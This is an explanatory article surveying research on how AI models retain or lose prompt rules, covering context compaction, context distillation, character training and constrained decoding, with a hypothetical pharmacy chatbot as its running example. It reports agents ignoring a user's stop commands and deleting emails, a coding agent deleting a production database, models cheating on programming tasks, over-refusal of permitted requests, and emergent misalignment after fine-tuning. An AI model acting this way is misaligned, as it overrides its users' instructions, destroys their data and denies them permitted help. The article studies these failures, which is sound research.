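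That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" within two minutes, while the agent carried on. The loss of an older message doesn't explain why these new ones had no effect. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and thought she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* likewise relies on her account.

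In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to carry on but did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in 2 of those, or 8%. It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75, or 37%.

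### What summaries leave out

Models break rules after a conversation is summarized because the summary omits the rules, not because the conversation is shorter. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), GLM-5.1 always obeyed company rules that it could see, even in a long conversation. It broke them 60% of the time after a summary that left them out, and never after the same summary with them put back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) made a similar comparison and found violations in 0% of cases when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it left them out.

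Summaries drop rules at widely varying rates. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. For one kind of conversation at 10,000 tokens, retention was near 90%. Calling a rule important helped somewhat, raising one model's retention from 24% to 38%. Most of the models were small or open, and the rules had little to do with the surrounding text, so there was no obvious reason to include them in a summary.

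Results from real sessions are milder. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 coding sessions and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. The summaries lost 6% of the constraints on what to build, compared with 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. A model can recover the first kind from its files, but the files don't record instructions such as "don't touch the login page".

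In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave frontier models three rules against cheating on a programming task. The first summary lacked about one rule and the tenth about two, although the models were asked to keep constraints when summarizing. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary on average, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. Task scores barely reflected these omissions, so a developer who watched only the scores would miss them. The cheating that occurred began before the first summary, so the missing rules didn't cause it.

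The pharmacy's eight rules are fairly safe from this, because its program sends the system prompt again with every request. Chen found no increase in violations when a company rule was in a system message that compaction did not change. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user and by 45 when they came from stored memory. The pharmacy could still lose the information its rules depend on. If a summary drops the age of the father's child, the chatbot can no longer tell that rule 6 applies, even though the rule is still in the prompt.

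### Reminders and pinned rules

A developer can repeat a rule after the summary, or pin it so the software copies it word for word into every summary.

| Test | Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | Repeat the rule once | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | Keep a separate list of rules | Correct choices between two options | 54% | 93–96% |
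| Chen, seven models | Pin the rule | Prohibited actions | 30% | 0% |

A small model writes the separate list. It reads only the user's messages and notes any rule it finds. Without the list, the models did barely better than guessing. Pinning used about 47 tokens. It works only for rules that someone can quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody wrote down.

Reminders work less predictably against fading. In *ContextEcho*, a reminder exchange of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual tone in nearly every model. It raised compliance by 8 points on four format rules it didn't demonstrate, but an unrelated exchange with the same structure did just as well, so the improvement may come from the interruption itself. Kruthof had models review the brief after the second and fourth turns, which reduced violations in some models but not others. This mixed result is what one would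 expect if the models hadn't forgotten the brief.

### Rules in unforeseen situations

In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails although the user had just repeated the rule. The user had also written something like "continue". An agent whose summary describes the task as deleting spam might take that as approval, because "until I tell you to" doesn't specify what counts as approval.

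Models can also apply a rule too broadly. Chen gave three models requests that the rules permitted, such as emailing a colleague under a rule against emailing outsiders. The models refused 10% of these requests when the rule stayed in its original place in the conversation and 1% when it was pinned.

The best-known recent agent accident is harder to classify. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports the founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, while working in a staging environment (a copy for testing), found mismatched credentials and tried to fix them by deleting a storage volume, using an access token that allowed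 far more than the company realised. The hosting provider later helped recover the data.

Crane wrote that the agent "confessed in writing", but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that some details come from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation after the event is more generated text and is weak evidence of which rules influenced the deletion. If the agent mistook the volume for part of the staging environment, even a clear ban on deleting production data would not have stopped it, but a token with narrower permissions would have.

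The pharmacy's rules have gaps of this kind. Suppose a paramedic without the order number asks what an unconscious customer ordered last week. Rule 8 forbids an answer, so a chatbot that refuses is following the rule exactly. Repeating or pinning the rule would only make the chatbot more likely to refuse.

### Which failures fine-tuning would address

Fine-tuning can reduce fading if the training includes long conversations. *DIAL* (2026), a method for steering a model's replies, was first trained only on single exchanges. Its effect weakened over ten turns, and its score was 0.75 at the tenth. When the researchers put unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns.

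Fine-tuning also protects a rule from compaction, because a summary can't remove anything from the weights. In Chen's results, compaction raised violations by 50 points for company rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for norms that models already learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Fine-tuning suits permanent rules but is impractical for an instruction like Yue's, which applied to one inbox. For such cases, a developer could train the model to write summaries that keep the user's rules. Better training on the instruction hierarchy wouldn't help, since a model can't give priority to a rule that is no longer in its input.

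Misapplied rules are the hardest to fix by training, because the people who wrote the rule usually also supply the training examples, which then have the same gaps. If nobody at the pharmacy thought of a paramedic when writing rule 8, the training set probably won't include one either. A model trained on many other exceptions might still handle her request sensibly, but the pharmacy would have no test case to check this.

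## Training the behaviour into the weights

The pharmacy could use context distillation to move the eight rules from its prompt into the weights. The prompt already produces the right reply most of the time, so the pharmacy doesn't have to write a training set by hand.

### Teacher and student

Context distillation uses two copies of a model. The teacher keeps its original weights, $\theta_0$, and sees the system prompt $s$. The student usually starts from the same weights, but it never sees $s$, and training changes its weights $\theta$. The procedure has four steps:

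1. The developer collects customer messages, such as questions about opening hours, orders and overdoses.
2. The teacher reads the eight rules and a message, and computes the probabilities of possible replies.
3. The student reads only the message and computes its own probabilities.
4. Training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes in two directions. The forward divergence is

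$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_y P_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is zero only if the student, without the prompt, gives every reply the same probability as the teacher does with the prompt. Minimising the loss amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, because the student's weights appear only in $\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$.

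The reverse divergence swaps the two distributions:

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)}$$

Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. The forward version heavily penalises the student for neglecting replies that the teacher often writes, while the reverse version heavily penalises it for writing replies that the teacher would almost never write.

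Suppose the teacher gives two kinds of good reply to messages about overdoses, short and long, and breaks a rule in 1% of its replies. For simplicity, suppose the student can learn only a broad distribution or a narrow one.

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good short reply | 49.5% | 33.3% | 98% |
| Good long reply | 49.5% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Reply that breaks a rule | 1% | 33.3% | 1% |
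| Forward divergence | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse divergence | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward divergence favours the broad student, which breaks a rule in a third of its replies. Reverse divergence favours the narrow one, which has nearly lost the long reply but breaks rules no more often than the teacher. Real students are much more flexible than these two, so the difference should be smaller in practice. Concentrating on the teacher's most common behaviour is also risky, because if the teacher ignored the overdose exception most of the time, a narrow student might ignore it nearly always.

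### On-Policy Context Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combine reverse divergence with a change in who writes the training replies. In ordinary context distillation, the student learns from the teacher's replies. In use, however, it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes that the teacher never made. With the on-policy method, the student writes a complete reply without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the message and the student's reply, and computes what it would have written at each position. Training minimises

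$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v} P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\theta_0}(v \mid s, x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $v$ runs over possible next tokens (in practice, only the student's most probable ones). If the student begins a reply about a four-year-old with "Give half a spoonful", the teacher, which has rule 6 in its input, will probably assign those words a low probability. Training then makes the student less likely to write them.

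Ye and colleagues tested this on two system prompts that another group had optimised automatically. One was for answering multiple-choice medical questions, and the other for judging whether a statement violates safety standards. Training took 50 steps of 128 examples each. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions per task.

| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
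|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy distillation beat ordinary distillation in five of the six cases. Both also beat the prompted model every time, which is surprising because a perfect copy would only have matched it. Discussing similar results in mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues point out that the student is trained on questions that the original model was never given. Part of the gain may also come from learning the expected form of answer. Without a prompt, the smallest Llama model scored 30.7% on the safety task, even though the task is a yes-or-no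 judgement, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the grader couldn't use.

These scores measure whether the answers were correct, not whether they complied with the prompt. They show that a student model can learn a prompt's effect on a narrow task, but not whether it could learn a set of eight rules in which one cancels another.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A student that matches its teacher exactly will break the rules just as often. If the prompted chatbot follows each rule 98% of the time, as assumed earlier, about 15% of its replies break at least one rule. Context distillation treats those replies as correct, because the teacher is its only source of information about what the rules require. It therefore can't be expected to fix a weakness in handling combinations of rules, although it may make the behaviour more consistent.

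The developer can improve on this by filtering. If $C$ is the set of replies that follow every rule, then training only on the teacher's replies in $C$ changes the target to

$$P_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x,\; y \in C) = \frac{P_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)}{\sum_{y' \in C} P_{\theta_0}(y' \mid s, x)} \quad \text{for } y \in C$$

and to zero for every other reply. Wallace and colleagues did something similar when they discarded replies in which their model had obeyed instructions hidden in a text.

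Filtering works only as well as the check, which is weakest for rules about meaning, like rule 6. Filtering also removes the most data from the cases where the student most needs examples. If the teacher handles 95% of questions about opening hours correctly but only 30% of overdose messages, the filtered set will contain few overdose examples unless the developer samples many more replies to those messages or corrects the failures by hand.

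On-policy distillation can't use this filter directly, because the student writes the replies and the teacher only supplies probabilities. But the developer can help the teacher during training by adding worked examples of difficult cases to its prompt, and a reminder after the customer's message. The student's prompt doesn't include these additions, so the teacher's prompt can be longer and slower to process than would be practical on the live website, where only the student runs.

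### Showing the prompt to the student again

Leaving the eight rules in the prompt as a precaution after distilling them into the weights can make the model less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models with the on-policy method in 14 combinations of model and task, then gave them back the prompt they had learned from. In eight of the 14 combinations, accuracy fell and the prompt turned a substantial share of correct answers into wrong ones.

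After training, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 74.8% on medical questions without the prompt and 65.3% with it. When given the prompt, the model got 15.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. In FrozenLake, a game where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, one student's win rate fell from 63.8% without the prompt to 52.6% with it. But another student won 73.4% of games without its prompt and 86.5% with it, presumably because it hadn't fully absorbed the prompt's guidance.

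This is probably because the training objective contains only $P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, the student's behaviour without the prompt. It does not constrain $P_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)$, the behaviour with the prompt, so changes that improve the first may damage the second.

Wang and colleagues propose adding a term that pulls the student's prompted output towards its unprompted output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \beta\, D\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)\big)$$

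This term uses the unprompted output as a fixed reference and changes only the prompted one. In 12 of the 14 cases, it reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added. The average reduction over all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For the Llama model above, the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But in the FrozenLake case where the prompt had helped, the win rate with the prompt dropped from 86.5% to 70.1%.

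The results come from a single training run per setting. In the games and mathematics tasks, the program sampled its answers at random, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had no effect. The medical and safety tests don't have this problem, because the program always chose the most probable token.

The remedy deliberately trains the student to behave the same with or without the prompt. That is fine while the rules don't change, but if the pharmacy later raises the limit in rule 3 from 120 words to 150, the student might ignore the new limit. Wang and colleagues didn't test edited prompts.

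### A weight change in under a second

Context distillation normally requires a new training run for every prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a second network that takes a text as input and outputs a LoRA adapter, which should have the same effect on the model as distilling the text. This network needs a lot of training in advance, but afterwards each new text takes only one pass through it.

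For short reading-comprehension passages, this took less than a second. Ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds, mostly because it also had to generate practice questions. A version that trained directly on the test question took about 40 seconds. On SQuAD, a standard set of such passages, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when it could read the passage. On two sets of long documents, showing the model the text again slightly improved the results, unlike in most cases Wang and colleagues studied.

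The method was trained and tested on facts in documents. The test most like a written instruction put the question into the adapter and left the passage in the prompt. The model's answers contained, on average, 59% of the words in the reference answers, but only 4% of the words it wrote matched the reference, because it wrote far too much. If the pharmacy turned its eight rules into an adapter this way, it would have little reason to expect replies to stay within 120 words.

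### Open Character Training

Rule 1, which gives the chatbot its role, may be the easiest of the eight to train. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants' characters but don't publish the full procedure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version with three stages:

1. A person writes a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. For a humorous assistant, one of them is that it isn't afraid to tease gently.
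2. A larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the model to prefer the larger model's answers.
3. The trained model writes about itself in letters, diary entries and biographies, and holds conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on 12,000 of these texts.

The second stage is a form of context distillation that also uses the student's own out-of-character answers as examples to avoid. The third is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

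Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into each of three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. To test how robust the characters were, they appended instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only" to 500 user prompts. A separate classifier then predicted which character each reply came from. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Character training was the most robust method on average, ahead of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Steering also worked well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen 2.5.

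This advantage is partly a matter of definition. Some of the eight appended instructions only asked for a neutral tone, and a prompted model that switches to one is doing what the user asked. Others asked the model to answer in whatever way felt most natural to it, and after character training the new character is what comes naturally. A trained character that stays sarcastic after a customer asks it to stop is robust, but not obviously better behaved. Rule 1 requires the chatbot to stay in its role, so the pharmacy would benefit from this robustness, but less so if the chatbot also learned to resist customers' reasonable requests about style.

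The third stage clearly helped in conversations that had started out of character. In this test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. With all three stages, the classifier's score for recognising the character was 0.95 out of 1 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the third stage, it was 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

The characters differed mostly in manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and casual versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rules on content, such as rule 6.

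### Playing a role and holding its beliefs

Training may change more than how a model speaks. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 people from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. One version had only a detailed system prompt, and another was also fine-tuned on 300 questions with in-character answers, which Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

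| Measure | System prompt | System prompt and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 98.4% |
| Worldview | 59.0 | 86.8 |

For identity, the model answered five questions on topics such as its name, birthplace and occupation, and a judge model counted the answers that fitted the character. For worldview, it answered five open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and the judge rated how much each answer sounded like the character, from 0 (generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern, with worldview scores of 58.8 and 83.0.

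The fine-tuned model kept its persona prompt during the test, so the gap of nearly 28 points measures only what training adds to a prompt. Also, despite its name, the worldview score doesn't measure whether the model's opinions match Darwin's. A reply with more Victorian phrasing could score higher without expressing a different belief, and the training answers were full of such phrasing.

Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to test whether a model fine-tuned to speak like Darwin also held his beliefs internally. The probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They applied it to claims that Darwin would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. On a scale where 0 is typical of statements the probe classifies as false and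 1 of those it classifies as true, fine-tuning moved these claims up by only 0.05, and the probe still mostly classified them as false.

A second test supported the same conclusion. The researchers put one of the false claims into the model's own earlier reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model maintained the claim 14.2% of the time. It often retracted the claim while staying in character.

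Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Llama trained this way defended such claims 62.3% of the time, and the claims moved up by 0.12 on the truth probe's scale. The model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. The change in behaviour is large, but the small probe shifts are hard to interpret because a truth probe may partly detect how plausible or familiar a statement sounds.

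Shallow training would suit the pharmacy better because it wants a chatbot that speaks as its assistant while keeping all the model's medical knowledge. A method strong enough to change what the model treats as true could be a disadvantage if the examples contain errors.

### Generalising from text and from training

A rule can also generalize differently depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same information. They invented facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't have seen before, often with made-up words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They either fine-tuned the model on these facts or put the whole training set, or a large sample of it, into the prompt. They then tested the model on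 questions whose answers followed from the facts but weren't stated in them.

The difference was greatest for reversals. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, the model almost never picked the right name when given only the description. It tended to pick names that had come last in other training sentences. With the same sentences in its prompt, it was right nearly every time. In-context learning was also much better at combining two statements, such as concluding from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

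The advantage was smaller when the facts formed a large, connected body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects. In that case, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answer from other facts. In-context learning barely helped on the hardest questions, which were about categories with only one fact in the training set.

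One experiment comes closer to testing whether models can follow rules. The model had to apply an invented procedure, similar to calculating derivatives, to combinations of rules that were absent from its examples. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples. Lampinen and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary.

An April 2026 study of formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, had a less one-sided result. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings from the same distribution as the training examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings from outside it. The studies' results are compatible if fine-tuning is good at reproducing a pattern from many examples, while in-context learning is better at drawing a conclusion that no example shows. The pharmacy's chatbot needs both abilities. Thousands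 of customers ask about opening hours in much the same way, but if a mother writes that her daughter has just started school, the chatbot has to work out that rule 6 applies.

Better training data can close much of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training set and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than in-context learning. The model was good at drawing these conclusions when the text was in its context, and fine-tuning then stored them in the weights.

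Context distillation can work in the same way. The prompted teacher applies rule 6 to the message about the schoolgirl, and the student learns from the result. How well the student handles unusual cases should depend largely on how varied the customer messages are. A developer who distils the rules using only ordinary questions would repeat the celebrity experiment and get a student that does well on familiar messages and badly on the rest.

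### Side effects and upkeep

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it performs on others. When Wang and colleagues distilled the medical prompt into a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the model's accuracy on the safety task fell substantially during training. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own replies, seems to reduce such damage. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a small Qwen model, and its medical accuracy ended up about 4 points higher with on-policy distillation than with ordinary distillation. After training on FrozenLake, another model's score for following written instructions fell from 67.3% to 65.1% with ordinary distillation, but only to 67.1% with the on-policy method.

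Character training can move particular abilities in either direction, even where the average hardly changes. When Maiya and colleagues trained Qwen on two benevolent characters, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47% or 48%. With the same characters, its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than 10 points. These results are a little less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that character training leaves general ability intact unless the character is meant to mislead.

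The most worrying side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models trained on bad medical advice. Between 6% and 12.6% of the models' answers to unrelated open questions were misaligned, compared with none before training. Harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, also moved much further towards "true" on the probe's scale than the characters' beliefs had. The bad advice was deliberate and made up the whole training set. A few mistakes in the pharmacy's data would probably do far less harm, but developers who train on medical conversations still have good reason to check every answer.

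Nobody can read a rule in the weights. The developer can keep the original prompt as documentation, but it records the instructions given to the teacher model, and the student may have learned something slightly different.

Changing a rule takes more work too. To raise the word limit in a distilled model, the developer has to generate new replies from the teacher, train again and retest all eight rules, since the new training could disturb any of them. The pharmacy would gain little in return, because its prompt is short and contains no secrets. It would save the cost of processing a few hundred tokens per request, and customers could no longer trick the chatbot into reciting its prompt.

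### Whether a better prompt would do as well

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if it has only been compared with a mediocre prompt. Developers usually write prompts by hand and stop when the results look good, but a program can search for better ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs the model on sample tasks, has a language model read the transcripts and explain what went wrong, and revises the prompt accordingly. In the reported tests, the program beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, by up to 20% and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks.

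The efficiency makes sense because a transcript can show why a reply failed, which a numerical reward can't. For example, a prompt optimiser might detect that the chatbot keeps putting the emergency number before the opening bracket of the JSON, and add a sentence saying where it belongs. Reinforcement learning would need many failed and successful replies to learn the correct position. But the comparison covers particular tasks and a limited amount of training, so it doesn't show that prompts would still perform better if training continued.

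Another comparison in the distillation experiments favours prompts more than the headline results suggest. Wang and colleagues used the same two tasks as Ye and colleagues but optimised a separate prompt for each model. The table shows accuracy for the original model with its optimised prompt and for the distilled model without a prompt. The distillation used the on-policy method without the extra term.

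| Task and model | Original, with prompt | Distilled, without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 69.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7% | 73.3% |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 78.5% |

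The prompt scored higher in seven of the eight cases, but by less than 3 points each time, which could be chance in any one test of about 500 questions. In the earlier experiments, distillation scored higher in all six comparisons, by 4 to 14 points. Tailoring the prompts to each model is a likely reason for the change. But the two groups' scores for untrained models without a prompt differ too, so something else in the set-up must also have changed.

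An optimised prompt can't give a fixed model a skill the model lacks, and it may not suit that model's successor. None of these comparisons measured how often a model follows several rules at once, or what happens when a customer argues with those rules.

The pharmacy should probably improve its prompt first. If that solves the problem, it can skip the training. Otherwise, the improved prompt will produce better outputs to train on.

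## What a prompt can be relied on for: roles, formats and safety rules

Whether a better prompt solves the pharmacy's problem depends on how often the pharmacy can tolerate each rule being broken. A chatbot that breaks a rule in 0.1% of replies breaks it about 1,000 times in a million replies. That is probably fine for a rule about tone, but for rule 8 it would mean disclosing orders to strangers that many times.

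### Influence, reliability and enforcement

A prompt influences a model if it changes how often the replies follow a rule. Most of the experiments so far show this kind of influence. To rely on the prompt, a developer also needs to know how often the replies still break the rule.

Let $D$ be the mix of messages that customers send, and let $C_x$ be the set of replies to message $x$ that keep the rule. The prompt is reliable to within a failure rate $\varepsilon$ if

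$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; P_\theta(y \notin C_x \mid s, x) \le \varepsilon$$

and it enforces the rule to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\max_x\; P_\theta(y \notin C_x \mid s, x) \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition concerns the average customer, and tests on a sample of messages can support it. The second concerns the worst possible message, and such tests can't establish it because no sample contains every message somebody might write. A prompt also can't bring $\varepsilon$ to exactly zero if the program samples from the model's full distribution, because the network gives every token a probability above zero.

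### Roles

A prompt is probably enough for rule 1. As noted earlier, Llama 3.3 70B kept its assigned identity with only a system prompt, and a polite assistant is close to the default behavior. A lapse would also do little harm.

More elaborate roles are easier to judge once the developer has split them into separate rules. In the prompt that Mu and colleagues collected for the duck in Baltimore's harbour, one rule allows only quacks and descriptions of the duck's actions, and another keeps its backstory secret until the user types an exact phrase. A prompt is a reasonable way to implement the first rule, but the second needn't depend on the model, because the program could leave the backstory out of the prompt until the user types the phrase.

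Training a persona is worthwhile when the character is the product, as in a game or a companion app. Such a character may be far from the model's default manner and has to last through long conversations with users who try to change it. Trained characters did better than prompted ones under these conditions. The developer also has to expect the character to stay the same long enough to justify the training and retesting.

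### Constrained decoding

Formats are a special case because software can check them one token at a time, before the model has finished. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each may hold. Software turns the schema into a grammar. At each step, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, gives all the others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

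$$P_C(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[y_t \in V_C(y_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

$V_C(y_{<t})$ is the set of tokens the grammar allows next, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model had given to the allowed tokens.

In the pharmacy's case, only a curly bracket can come first, so its probability goes from 0.99 to 1. Later, the "urgent" field must be `true` or `false`. If the model gives 0.6 to `true`, 0.2 to `false` and 0.2 to other tokens, such as "yes", masking turns these into 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

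This works whatever the customer writes. The mother who asked for plain text would get JSON even from a model that would otherwise have followed her request. It fails mainly when a reply reaches the output limit before the closing bracket.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks, such as reading the items off a receipt. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's replies fitted the schema without masking, and all of them did with masking, under both software packages tested, XGrammar and Outlines. XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4% for most models, while Outlines usually slowed it by 9% to 13%.

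### Valid replies with the wrong content

Masking fixes some errors of content as well as errors of format. Two of Chavan's models had written receipt prices as text, and masking forced them to write numbers, which were correct. But when asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model requested only the search. Masking didn't prevent this because the schema accepted a list with one action. A larger model requested both actions, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

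Larger models also give replies that fit the required format but contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.3% of the time across all the sources. However, the best model filled in only 83.0% of the values correctly on ordinary text, and the best figure on meeting transcripts, which were much longer, was 23.7%. The scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could. They also work for a company whose own model was among the 21. Still, a pharmacy that checked only the format of replies like these would see almost no failures.

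For the pharmacy, `{"answer": "Give half a spoonful", "urgent": false}` is perfectly valid JSON.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

Developers often worry that forcing a format makes a model less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that it usually can't, if everything else stays the same. Multiplying the formula above over all the tokens of a valid reply gives

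$$P_C(y \mid s, x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid s, x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so masking leaves every valid reply at least as likely as before, including the right answer if it is valid.

The proof holds only if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the grammar permits the right answer. A schema that limited the "answer" field to 120 words would violate the last condition, because rule 7 sometimes requires a longer one.

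The result also doesn't rule out some distortion. Suppose a model starts its reply in one of two ways, equally often. After the first opening it finishes validly 10% of the time, and after the second it always does. Discarding the invalid replies would leave one reply of the first kind for every ten of the second. Masking instead produces the two kinds equally often, because it rescales the probabilities at each step separately and forces a valid ending even when the model would seldom have completed that opening in the right format. Generating a whole reply, checking it and trying again if it is invalid would avoid this distortion, but would take extra attempts.

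In experiments, the format a prompt asks for seems to matter more than masking. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names. With identical prompts and reasoning, using masking to restrict the answer to four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% in a small Qwen model and from 86.8% to 89.9% in a larger one. Across their experiments, the gains from masking reached 17.4%. But in four of six models, accuracy was well below these levels when the model had to write its reasoning inside a JSON field, even though both setups used masking. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the more accurate setup a second, 32-billion-weight model extracted the answer. They also tested a method that needs less computation, in which one model reasons in ordinary text and masking starts only when it reaches the answer.

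Commercial structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding, can produce fewer valid outputs than putting the schema in the prompt. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 long or complicated documents. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid, compared with 37% in the providers' structured-output modes. The main reason was that the providers rejected some schemas outright, including one for CVs that had worked 62% of the time in a prompt.

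Where the schemas were accepted, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with reading the document. But an invalid output scored zero on every field, so one or two failed documents out of ten could account for most of that fall. On research papers, the same mode raised GPT-5's score from 0% to 32.3% and GPT-5.2's from 6.2% to 51.0%.

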